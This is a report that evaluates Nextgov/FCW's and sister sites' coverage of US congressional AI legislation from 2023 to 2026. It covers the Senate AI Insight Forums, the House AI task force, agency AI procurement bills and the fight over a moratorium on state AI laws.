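# Nextgov/FCW's coverage of AI legislation and oversight in the US Congress

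## What Nextgov/FCW is and how it reports on Congress

Nextgov/FCW is a trade news site about technology in the United States federal government. Its reporters cover cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, government purchasing and the replacement of agencies' old computer systems, along with the laws and policies that affect them. Congress is one of several subjects the site covers, and it has followed lawmakers' work on AI from the Senate's closed-door meetings with experts in 2023 to the 2026 bills on advanced AI. GovExec, a Washington company, owns the site. It publishes news for government officials and sells marketing and market intelligence to businesses that supply the government.

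### Owner, readers and income

Nextgov/FCW was formed by the merger of two publications. FCW, short for Federal Computer Week, began as a print weekly in 1987, and Nextgov dates from 2008, according to Nextgov/FCW's *About* page. The two competed until 2021, when GovExec bought the public-sector titles of the publisher 1105 Media, a deal it announced that August (GovExec, 2021). Nextgov then covered emerging technology and FCW covered procurement and policy, until the two merged in May 2023. Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider (2023) wrote in *Combining FCW and Nextgov* that the most important federal projects now mix technology, policy, personnel and politics, and that splitting the audience did not serve "our readers or our customers".

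Nextgov/FCW's readers are mostly contractors and officials who run or buy government technology, and its customers are companies that want to reach those officials. GovExec describes itself as a platform for businesses serving the public sector and says it has contact with more than four million government decision-makers. Its private equity owner, Growth Catalyst Partners, took control in 2020, according to GovExec's *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020).

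In early 2025 GovExec offered advertisers half-price sponsorship of breaking-news alerts, including Nextgov/FCW's, with a single advertiser taking all the space. GovExec's flyer *Native Advertising* offers a custom article of 500 to 800 words with placement in the "editorial news river", plus two years on a separate channel for sponsored pieces. Its 2023 media kit listed e-books by topic, with the number of sales leads an advertiser could expect. Events also bring in business, and reporters take part in them. GovExec billed Natalie Alms, who covers federal technology policy and the government's tech workforce for Nextgov/FCW, as a speaker at one. In February 2026 the chief executive, Tim Hartman, named events, research and membership as the company's "renewed focus" in a statement from GovExec (2026).

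This probably helps explain why Nextgov/FCW stories often begin with what a bill would make an agency do, because people who work in or sell to agencies want to know this. None of it is evidence that an advertiser has shaped a story about Congress.

Nextgov/FCW's stories also run on GovExec's other sites, including Route Fifty, which covers state and local government, and Defense One, which covers the military. GovExec (2024) announced that it had merged the editorial teams of Route Fifty and Nextgov/FCW under one executive editor, Jessie Bur. The company attributed the merger to readers' demand for more state and local coverage; Roush (2024), in *NextGov, Route Fifty tap Bur as executive editor*, added that the company had laid off an undisclosed number of staff. Stories may get new headlines when they move between sites. For example, Government Executive, the company's general title, ran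 a Nextgov/FCW story on the federal system for tracking software flaws as *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). For fact-checking, the same story on three GovExec sites therefore counts as one piece of reporting.

Alexandra Kelley, who covers emerging technology, is the reporter named most often in this report. Route Fifty's *Author Archive* collects Kelley's stories on subjects ranging from hearings on chatbots to the fight over state AI laws, and Defense One's *Author Archive* has others on the Pentagon's plans for AI. David DiMolfetta covers cybersecurity. Edward Graham, the managing editor, covers national security technology and veterans' affairs. Nextgov/FCW's *Author Archive* shows that Graham also writes many of the weekly summaries of new bills.

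### How a bill moves

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. A committee may hold hearings on it and then a markup, a session in which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. After that the full chamber can vote. The other chamber must pass the same text before it goes to the president for signature. Introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills never get past referral, so an introduction is weak evidence that a bill will become law. Each chamber numbers its bills in order through a two-year Congress. The House had reached number 7158 by January 20, 2026, and the Senate reached 5252 that August. Committees have time for only a small share of these, which their chairs choose, and any bill that has not passed when the Congress ends expires.

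A bill's text can also change completely as it moves through Congress. In May 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee sent the full Senate a bill requiring age checks for chatbots, which senators had introduced the previous October. In the version that U.S. Congress (2026) published, new text replaces everything after the enacting clause. A news story written when the bill was introduced would therefore describe text that has since been replaced.

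A discussion draft is text that lawmakers publish for comment before formally introducing a bill. U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is labeled a discussion draft on its first page, and the space for a bill number is blank. It would use preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to attach it to a reconciliation bill, because most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A reconciliation bill is a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, under limits on what it may contain.

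### The forms the coverage takes

Some stories focus on a single bill. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connected a November proposal to a run of technology outages and also covered lawmakers' plans for safeguards on the AI agents that federal agencies use. Other stories report testimony from hearings. In one, Kelley covered psychologists who told Congress they were worried about AI in mental health care, particularly for children and adolescents. Still others come from an interview or a public talk by one lawmaker, such as Kelley's piece on Rep. Jay Obernolte, who said that the moratorium was never meant as a "long-term solution". An interview gives one member's account of where a bill stands, usually from a member who wants it to pass, while a hearing puts several people on the record, often from both parties.

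Nextgov/FCW's newest form of congressional coverage is a weekly roundup, *Tech Bills of the Week*, which began in January 2026. In the first edition, the newsroom said it wanted to turn a "deluge" of bills on AI and technology into an "easily digestible weekly summary" of what readers most need to know. That edition covered only three bills, in fair detail. For a proposal to create civil rights offices in agencies that use AI, the reporters traced the Senate version to December 2023 and the House version to November 2024, and explained how differently the Trump administration understands bias in AI. Later editions cover more bills in less detail.

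By autumn, the Nextgov/FCW index of the series covered topics from rules on license-plate readers to a proposed ban on superintelligent AI. Other outlets had begun to draw on the series. In July, The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* took its list of bills from the roundup and added that almost none were likely to pass. Readers new to Congress need that caveat, but neither of the two editions examined below includes anything like it.

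### The edition of late January 2026

Nextgov/FCW's late January 2026 edition, published in a week when the Senate was away, has seven items at very different stages of the process.

| Item | Stage at the time | What the item rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding AI Voices Act | House introduction, January 20 | Sponsor's press release |
| AI public awareness campaign | House introduction, January 20 | Bill text or sponsors' release (no document named) |
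| Age checks for chatbots | House introduction, January 22 | Apparently the bill's official title |
| AI review of regulations | House introduction, January 22 | Sponsors' press release |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Through committee, January 21 | Committee vote and a co-sponsor's statement |
| AI for Main Street Act | Through the House, 395-14, January 20 | Floor vote |
| Markey's letter on chatbot advertising | Not a bill | The letter and a press release |

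The Expanding AI Voices Act would write into law a National Science Foundation program that widens access to AI education, for example at rural universities and minority-serving institutions. The quotation in the Nextgov/FCW item matches the press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026). Nextgov/FCW called the bill new, but only its number was new. An earlier version passed a committee markup in September 2024, as the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2024) announced at the time, but expired when that Congress ended. From that history, readers would have learned that the idea had support and that committee approval had not been enough for it to become law. FedScoop, a competing site, published a separate story on the 2026 bill a week later, drawing on the same press release.

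Nextgov/FCW gave two dates for the bill that would have the Commerce Department run a campaign to teach the public about AI's risks and benefits. It wrote that Reps. Obernolte and Nanette Barragán "introduced" the bill earlier in January and "formally filed" it on January 20. In the House these are the same act, and U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2026) gives only the January 20 date. The earlier date comes from a January 7 press release, Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán's *Reps. Barragán, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Public Understanding* (2026), in which the sponsors said they were introducing the bill that day. The reporters seem to have noticed the mismatch and kept both dates. Here too, they left out the bill's history. A Senate committee had reported a version in December 2024, according to U.S. Congress,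 and four senators reintroduced it in 2025 under the same title.

The chatbot item is the least detailed. Its one sentence on what Rep. Michael Lawler's bill would do repeats, almost word for word, the official title of U.S. Congress' *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2026), and the item never names the bill. Nextgov/FCW explained that it had asked Lawler's office for bill materials and had not received any before publishing. It could still have pointed readers to Sen. Jon Husted's Senate bill of the same name, U.S. Congress' *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025), whose text had been public since September. A reporter could not have assumed, however, that the two bills matched clause for clause.

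Nextgov/FCW correctly reported that Lawler introduced the bill on Thursday, January 22, the official date. Office of Rep. Mike Lawler's *Lawler Introduces Legislation to Protect Children From Harmful AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), a press release issued on January 27, after the edition, wrongly says he introduced it "today".

Husted appears in the next item, on a bill by Rep. Blake Moore that would have the White House budget office use AI each year to find outdated federal regulations. Agencies would then decide what to remove. U.S. Congress' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2026) confirms the edition's introduction date and both committees. The edition also mentions Husted's Senate companion from the previous March. The description and the Husted quotation both stay close to the sponsors' press release, which Utah Policy's *Rep. Blake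 Moore introduces legislation to identify redundant and outdated rules* reprinted. Most of the quotation was ten months old, and nearly the same words about cutting waste and saving time appear in Office of Sen. Jon Husted's *Husted introduces bill leveraging AI to increase efficiency within federal code* (2025). FedScoop also worked from the release, but it quoted the sponsors' assurance that the tool would not "make automatic cuts", which more directly addresses the obvious worry about such a bill.

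Two bills had advanced that week, and Nextgov/FCW put both under a heading that says they advanced "out of committee". The heading is accurate for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require licenses for exporting certain advanced AI chips to countries of concern. Nextgov/FCW reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it "overwhelmingly", but gives no vote count and names a co-sponsor but not the bill's author. The heading understates the progress of the AI for Main Street Act, which the full House had already passed, 395 to 14, and which needed only the approval of the Senate and the president. This bill was the closest to becoming law, but it got two sentences. It would have the national network of small business development centers help firms with questions about using AI.

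The longest item reports that Sen. Ed Markey wrote to seven technology executives, after news that OpenAI would run advertisements in ChatGPT, to ask how they would protect users' privacy. A senator's letter cannot become law or compel an answer, but it can embarrass a company or help lead to a hearing. The item sets out Markey's questions in useful detail but includes no response from the companies. The rest of the edition quotes no opponents of any bill, including the 14 members who voted against the AI for Main Street Act.

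### A small check on accuracy

An August 2026 edition of Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) identified Sen. Bill Hagerty as "R-Texas". Hagerty represents Tennessee, as shown in Office of Sen. Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) and the official record, U.S. Congress' *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026). The same item misspells Sen. Catherine Cortez Masto's name as "Cortez Mastro". The article carries no correction of either mistake. The January edition misspells the name of Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, as "Even Spiegel".

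Nextgov/FCW and Hagerty's office described what his bill would do differently. The bill concerns distillation, the practice of training one AI model on another's output, when foreign companies do it to American models without permission. Nextgov/FCW wrote that the Commerce and Treasury departments "would be tasked with imposing" export controls and sanctions on the companies identified. Hagerty's office wrote that the bill would "authorize" those penalties. Nextgov/FCW's wording suggests that the departments would have to impose the penalties, while the office's wording suggests that they could choose not to. A reader who needs to know which is correct would need to check the bill text.

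Two editions are a small sample, and their factual errors are mostly in names and labels. The introduction dates, which could mislead a reader about a bill's progress if they were wrong, are largely correct. The dates given for the awareness campaign bill (January 20), Lawler's and Moore's bills (January 22) and Hagerty's bill (August 5) all match the official record.

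## Senate forums, agency AI bills and the House task force, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, Nextgov/FCW's *Tech legislation to watch in Congress ahead of summer recess* listed the technology bills that committees were trying to finish before the break. AI was a small part of the list, which also included bills on cybersecurity hiring, software licenses and aging computer systems. One House bill would have opened an existing AI training program to the government's technology and data workers, supervisors and managers. In the Senate, Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the homeland security committee, wanted every agency to have a chief AI officer, which only a handful had at the time.

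Under Peters's bill, the AI LEAD Act, each agency's chief AI officer would promote AI innovation and develop the agency's policies for using the technology. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would set up a council of these officers and issue guidance requiring agencies to create AI governance boards. Nextgov/FCW also reported that the bill was on the agenda for a markup, but that the senators had stopped for the day before reaching it. The bill never became law, but agencies got chief AI officers anyway because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for them. In June 2024, Peters was still trying to write the officers' council into law, as part of a bill on buying AI.

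### The AI Insight Forums

In June 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called the "traditional approach of committee hearings" insufficient and promised a series of forums with outside experts, according to Miller (2023) in Tech Policy Press's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. Schumer hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The law firm Covington wrote in *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) that the forums were meant to educate senators so that they could reach consensus outside the normal committee process.

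The nine Senate forums ran from September 13 to December 6, 2023. The first was a general discussion, and the others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses of AI, elections and democracy, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, extreme risks, and national security. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, along with labor and civil rights leaders. Later forums had fewer celebrities and about 20 guests each. Senators' interest seems to have faded. More than 65 attended the first forum, but Miller lists only two besides the hosts at the one on extreme risks.

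Rounds said the closed meeting would help legislators get good information before they regulated. That explains inviting experts but hardly justifies excluding the press and public. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also criticized the format, worrying in *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* that Congress was deferring too much to corporate power. Miller counted 13 union representatives among the 127 people who attended the first seven forums. Two civil society groups and one union attended the national security forum alongside many technology and defense companies. Sens. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley worked on a separate AI framework through the usual committee process.

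Schumer responded to the case for hearings by saying they could not keep up with the technology. After the first forum, he reported that everyone present had raised a hand when asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI. That is weak evidence of agreement, since a chief executive can endorse "a role" without conceding anything.

### What Nextgov/FCW learned of the closed meetings

Alexandra Kelley's story that week, Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers grapple with AI’s potential as they consider future regulations* (2023), previewed the first forum. Kelley worked from two public events held on September 12: a Washington Post forum with Rounds and Heinrich, and a Senate Judiciary hearing with executives from Microsoft and Nvidia. Rounds thought a "light" approach would probably work better than strict laws and expected privacy to be hard to legislate on. Microsoft's Brad Smith wanted licenses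 for some high-risk uses of AI. (The text makes Smith a "vice president" of Microsoft, while the photo caption has the correct title, vice chair and president.)

The most useful remark in the story came from Heinrich, who said the final legislation would depend on individual committees and on where senators could find consensus. Readers therefore had reason not to expect a bill from the forums themselves. Rounds said much the same after the last forum, in December, when he told reporters it was time for the committees to step in.

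FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators* covered the meeting itself, drawing on remarks by Schumer and Rounds afterward and interviews with attendees. It reported that the group had debated whether to create a new AI agency or rely on existing ones, and that Schumer thought deceptive AI content was the most urgent problem because of the coming presidential election. Rounds wanted a pool of AI specialists that agencies could share. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, said the main debates were about openness and transparency. FedScoop also noted that companies had made no significant voluntary commitments.

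The roundup that Nextgov/FCW published at the end of the week is a fairer comparison than a preview. *Congress's week of AI* (2023) is long and covers the forum, several hearings, a hackathon at the Capitol and new White House agreements with AI companies, but it has almost nothing from inside the forum. It reports Musk's call for a "referee" to keep companies safe without saying whether he made it in the meeting or outside, and it quotes no senator. Most of its comments come from people it does not place in the room, including executives at five software or security firms, who favored cooperation between government and industry. Their views may well have interested Nextgov/FCW's readers, many of whom work for such firms, but did not show what senators had heard.

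Outside reporters could still cover the closed forums by interviewing participants, who were free to talk, and Miller reconstructed much of the eighth forum this way. Schumer opened it by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tech Policy Press that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. This is one participant's view of the others, and a transcript would be better evidence.

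The four hosts published a policy roadmap on May 15, 2024. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, described it as a starting point for further discussion and recalled critics' complaint that it lacked specific legislative proposals. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who was then leading the House's study of AI, said the roadmap focused more on matters such as the government's use of AI, according to MeriTalk, another news site on government technology. That should have made it especially relevant to Nextgov/FCW's readers. Yet neither the site's story on Peters's procurement bill, published less than a month later, nor its December story on the House report mentions the roadmap. A comparison in the December story would have helped readers see what was new in the report.

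### A hearing on agencies' own use of AI

On September 14, 2023, the day after the first forum, a House Oversight subcommittee questioned three officials in public. GovExec, Nextgov/FCW's parent company, covered the session in *Agency leaders see data analytics and customer service uses for AI* (2023). Eric Hysen of the Department of Homeland Security said the department had used AI to rescue victims from abusive living situations and to resolve cold cases, and was prioritizing large language models as a defense against cyberattacks. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, discussed improving the data behind the military's systems. He warned that AI is not a "monolithic technology" and that each use needs its own data and its own measure of success, with people in a position to catch mistakes. Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office, saw large benefits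 in using AI for the routine exchange of information between agencies and citizens.

GovExec gave no figures for any of this, so readers could not judge how often the systems worked or failed. The story also uses Hysen's surname without giving a first name or title. It names no members of Congress and reports none of their questions. According to the House Oversight Committee's summary, *Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence Poses Promise, Peril*, members asked about current and planned uses, and about how the government would protect privacy and civil liberties. The committee's official record, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), lists further written questions from Reps. Nancy Mace and Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's chair and its senior Democrat.

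More importantly, the GovExec story didn't report that Prabhakar, a senior White House official, expected new laws. Axios (2023) reported her view that existing law could deal with some of AI's risks but that "in some cases, we do expect that legislation will be required." For anyone following Congress, that was probably the most newsworthy sentence of the hearing. The GovExec story did give a good account of what agencies were doing with AI.

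### A procurement bill, step by step

Peters spoke at another hearing that month in favor of putting rules for AI purchases into law. Nine months later he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act. Nextgov/FCW's reporting on the bill appeared on a sister site for contractors, as Washington Technology's *Senators look to mitigate risks in AI procurement* (2024). The bill as introduced, U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), sets out the steps an agency would follow when buying AI.

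Before buying a system, the agency would assess the risks and likely effects of the intended use. It would have to address the results in the purchase and consult a team of experts, which could include technologists, lawyers, and privacy and civil rights officers. If the use counted as high risk, the agency could not acquire the system, even if it was free and open-source software, until the contract or agreement included certain terms. These would limit the system to the operating conditions set for it, let the government keep the rights to its data, and require the supplier to store that data separately and not train commercial products on it. An agency head could waive the data terms only in writing.

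During use, the agency would have to keep testing and evaluating the system, and it could demand documentation from the companies involved.

After an "adverse incident", the company that supplied or operated the system would have to notify the agency, explain the cause and hand over the relevant data. The bill defines such incidents broadly, including both deaths and the denial of a benefit to someone who qualified for it. The agency could suspend the system, temporarily or permanently, if its risks to rights or safety became unacceptable, or if the company failed to comply with the latest federal risk management framework within 180 days of an update.

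Washington Technology correctly reported the risk classes, incident reporting and continuous testing. It did not mention the right to suspend a system or the ban on training commercial products with government data, although both would matter greatly to a company selling AI to an agency. The story also implies that the contract terms would cover all AI purchases. Under the bill, agencies would consider data ownership and privacy when planning any AI purchase, but the detailed mandatory terms apply to high-risk uses. The story quotes only supporters of the bill, namely Peters and the president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. The claim that it would be the first law of its kind came from a committee spokesperson.

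The story ends with the bill's introduction and does not discuss its prospects. Ten days after the introduction, a summary by the law firm Mintz, *Senators Introduce Bill for AI Procurement and Use by Federal Agencies* (2024), said a markup was expected that summer. The committee marked up and approved the bill on July 31, according to LegiScan's *US SB4495* (2024), and formally sent it to the full Senate on December 16, with the whole text replaced. The Congress ended less than three weeks later, and the bill expired.

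### The House AI Task Force

The day after Peters's committee reported the procurement bill, the House published its own plan for AI. Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries had created a task force in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Two Californians, Republican Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. The members consulted more than 100 technical experts, officials, academics and business leaders, according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. MeriTalk reported before the plan's release that Obernolte wanted every member and both party leaders to sign off on it. That goal probably favored recommendations that nobody strongly opposed.

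Accounts differ on how many recommendations the 273-page report makes. Kudrin and colleagues give 85. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes a sentence from the report that gives the number as 89. Nextgov/FCW later wrote "more than 80", which is consistent with both figures.

Under the report's seven principles, lawmakers should work out whether a problem is really new to AI, promote innovation, protect people from harm and help the government use AI. They should also leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee each sector, proceed in small steps and keep people at the center of policy. Nextgov/FCW's story, *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024), ran on Route Fifty, the company's state and local site. It lists all seven principles and explains well why the task force favored small steps. Obernolte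 told reporters it would be "foolish" to think Congress knew enough to pass one big bill and be done, and he wanted to divide the job into "bite-sized pieces".

The first chapter, which Kudrin and colleagues summarize, covers the government's own use of AI. Congress's auditors had surveyed 23 agencies, and 20 reported using AI, but the task force found no single source of comprehensive guidance for them. It recommended that agencies disclose how they develop and use AI, including the data involved. If the data had to stay secret, they could describe their methods instead. OMB would set policy, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would give technical help. The chapter also called for new ways to hire AI specialists and suggested using AI to modernize old computer systems, whose upkeep takes 80 percent of federal technology spending.

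These are Nextgov/FCW's core subjects, but its story barely covers them. It names education, healthcare, finance and agriculture as sectors the report covers and reduces the government chapter to one phrase in the list of principles. It also omits the chapter on preemption, which the Great American AI Act draft took up in 2026. FedScoop, by contrast, opened with federal agencies' adoption of AI. It also reported, from the press conference, that lawmakers were already discussing AI with the incoming Trump administration. Nextgov/FCW left this out and called the administration's position on AI "opaque" apart from the promise to repeal Biden's order.

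Nextgov/FCW's coverage also leaves out funding. Relying on existing regulators works only if they have staff and budgets, and Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) pointed out that Congress was about to pass a stopgap spending bill that would leave key technology agencies underfunded. Nextgov/FCW wrote that industry voices were positive and quoted one person, from a technology think tank, while Iyer and Hendrix collected fifteen responses within three days.

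### What became of the recommendations

Nextgov/FCW returned to the report six months later in *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had served on the task force, said that all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific bills. Some had cleared committees in 2024 but failed to reach the House floor "for strange but real reasons". The story does not explain those reasons, which readers would need to know to judge whether the next attempt would go better. Sponsors had since reintroduced every bill, but no committee had taken any up.

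Beyer blamed the delay on other business, including President Trump's "One Big, Beautiful Bill", and hoped that a number of the proposals would reach the floor "in the coming months". One was the CREATE AI Act, which he had introduced with Obernolte. MeriTalk explained that the act would make permanent a National Science Foundation pilot that gives researchers shared resources for AI work. The interview came from a webinar with GovExec, and the story quotes only Beyer. A committee chair might have given a different reason for the delay. Nextgov/FCW also did not mention that the bill Beyer blamed then included the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

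By Beyer's account, the hope was largely disappointed. At a 2026 conference, he said Congress had made little progress on AI since the task force, apart from the Take It Down Act, MeriTalk reported. That law, which deals with intimate images published without consent, had already been enacted when the webinar aired. Beyer guessed that perhaps 25 of about 430 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy. The House did pass the AI for Main Street Act in January 2026, which fits the task force's advice to help small businesses learn about AI.

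## The fight over state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

The "One Big, Beautiful Bill" that Beyer blamed for delaying the task force's proposals would also have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed the reconciliation bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. The law firm Proskauer's *Big Beautiful Bill Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities for Now* quotes the provision, which covered "any law or regulation" that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

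Several of GovExec's stories on the dispute ran on Route Fifty, Nextgov/FCW's sister site. Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) said the bill would block states from "regulating or enforcing new laws". This understates the provision, which would also have applied to laws already in force, as 40 state attorneys general pointed out in a letter quoted later in the story.

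### Arguments for and against the moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Rep. Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican whom Route Fifty wrongly placed in Indiana, told a hearing that a patchwork was bad for innovation, businesses and consumers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, testified that contradictory regulation would hit small technology companies hard and that a moratorium would give them "breathing space". After the moratorium failed, Thierer said companies would have to follow the strictest rules everywhere, so California and New York would in effect write national policy. That is a serious reply to the governors and legislators who called states laboratories of democracy, because one state's experiment would bind companies across the country.

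Opponents replied that Congress had passed very little that could replace the state laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that a moratorium made sense only if Congress was about to pass broad protections or AI would turn out to be harmless. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told a Senate hearing that Congress could not "call for a moratorium" before passing a federal law to override the state ones. She was therefore open to preemption but objected to a moratorium coming first. Rep. Jay Obernolte also wanted strong federal rules, but supported stopping the states first.

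The coverage presented both sides at length but did less to test their claims. None of the three Route Fifty stories on the 2025 moratorium names two state laws that conflict, or estimates a company's cost of complying with several at once. Opponents of the moratorium gave more specific examples, such as a Tennessee law protecting recording artists from AI imitations and a Utah program that lets companies test new AI products while the state studies their effects.

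### How the broadband condition would have worked

The House provision was vulnerable in the Senate under the Byrd Rule, which bars senators from using reconciliation for provisions that are mainly about policy outside the budget. A flat ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. Route Fifty mentioned the rule in May but described it as limiting "the number" of extraneous provisions, when it applies to any extraneous provision.

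Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend high-speed internet. A state would have to observe a "temporary pause" on its AI laws to get additional BEAD money, but could keep enforcing them if it turned the money down. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this version complied with them, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

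People disagreed about how much money a state would have put at risk. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text held all $42 billion of BEAD funding hostage. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* reported that senators had revised the text to limit its effect on broadband funding, but that it was still disputed whether states could lose access to the larger funds. This was probably the most important question about the Senate version for state governments, since refusing a modest new grant is much easier than giving up an existing one.

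### The compromise and the 99-1 vote

Blackburn and Cruz then agreed on a compromise that would have cut the pause to five years but kept the link to broadband money. It would also have exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Andrews's report for the privacy association IAPP, explained why critics distrusted the exemptions. The text would still have barred states from passing laws that burdened the use of AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology expected lawsuits over what that meant. Court rulings could then have produced a new patchwork of rules.

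Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than a day after making it. She joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins on an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. The House accepted the Senate's bill two days later, and President Trump signed it on July 4.

Nextgov/FCW's story on the vote, republished as Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, includes statements Blackburn and Cruz gave the site. Blackburn thanked Cruz for trying to find acceptable language but said the current wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." In a statement given before the amendment was introduced, Cruz said the moratorium preserved states' power to protect consumers and creators. The story also explains the moratorium's practical effect well. A state that enforced its AI laws would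 have risked federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, and Tennessee might have stopped enforcing its laws on deepfakes and on AI in education.

The Nextgov/FCW story is less reliable on the negotiations. It called the talks over a five-year pause "unsuccessful", but both Andrews and Inside Privacy reported that the two senators reached an agreement that then fell apart. The story therefore misses that Blackburn had briefly accepted a moratorium. It also leaves out the exemptions, so readers could not tell what she had been offered or why it was not enough. Andrews quoted a fuller explanation from Blackburn's floor speech, in which she said Congress had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" and listed bills it had failed to pass.

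The one vote against came from Thom Tillis, the Republican who had worked with Gary Peters on the AI procurement bill. Inside Privacy identified him, but neither the site nor Andrews did. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, as Andrews reported, though a reader of the site's story could easily assume he cast the vote against, since he is the only senator in it who defends the moratorium.

The 99-1 count is poor evidence of how many senators opposed the idea of a moratorium, because at least one firm supporter, Cruz, voted with the majority once the compromise had collapsed. Markey said in a statement that the count sent "a clear message", and the other opponents in the story treated it the same way.

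*Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic minority, includes some details that Nextgov/FCW left out. It gives the $42 billion figure and a dated list of steps in the campaign against the moratorium, including a June roundtable that Cantwell and Blackburn held with their states' attorneys general. The release puts Cantwell at the center, saying that she and Markey had already introduced an amendment to strip the provision before she offered the same one with Blackburn, whereas Nextgov/FCW credited Blackburn with leading the effort. It omits the dissenter's name and the dispute over the size of the funding threat. A reporter could have used the $42 billion figure and noted that it came from a party to the fight.

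### A second attempt, and an executive order

Within days, Route Fifty's *AI moratorium could return despite removal from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’* (2025) reported that experts expected another attempt. The prediction was correct, but the story offered little support for it. It quotes only one source predicting a return, the ALFA Institute, a technology accelerator that favored the moratorium and promised that the idea would "live to fight another day". Inside Privacy quoted a better source, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who said, "We're still gonna work it".

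In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were trying to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defense bill, according to StateScoop. Lawmakers often try to attach unrelated measures to the defense bill because Congress passes one every year, but unlike a reconciliation bill, it normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents organized again, and in a November 26 letter to congressional leaders, released by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), lawmakers objected to any "sweeping moratorium" in the bill. By December 2, Scalise was telling reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and that leaders were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

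Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to leftover BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks. This revived the funding condition from Cruz's bill without a vote in Congress. The order also called for recommendations for a federal law.

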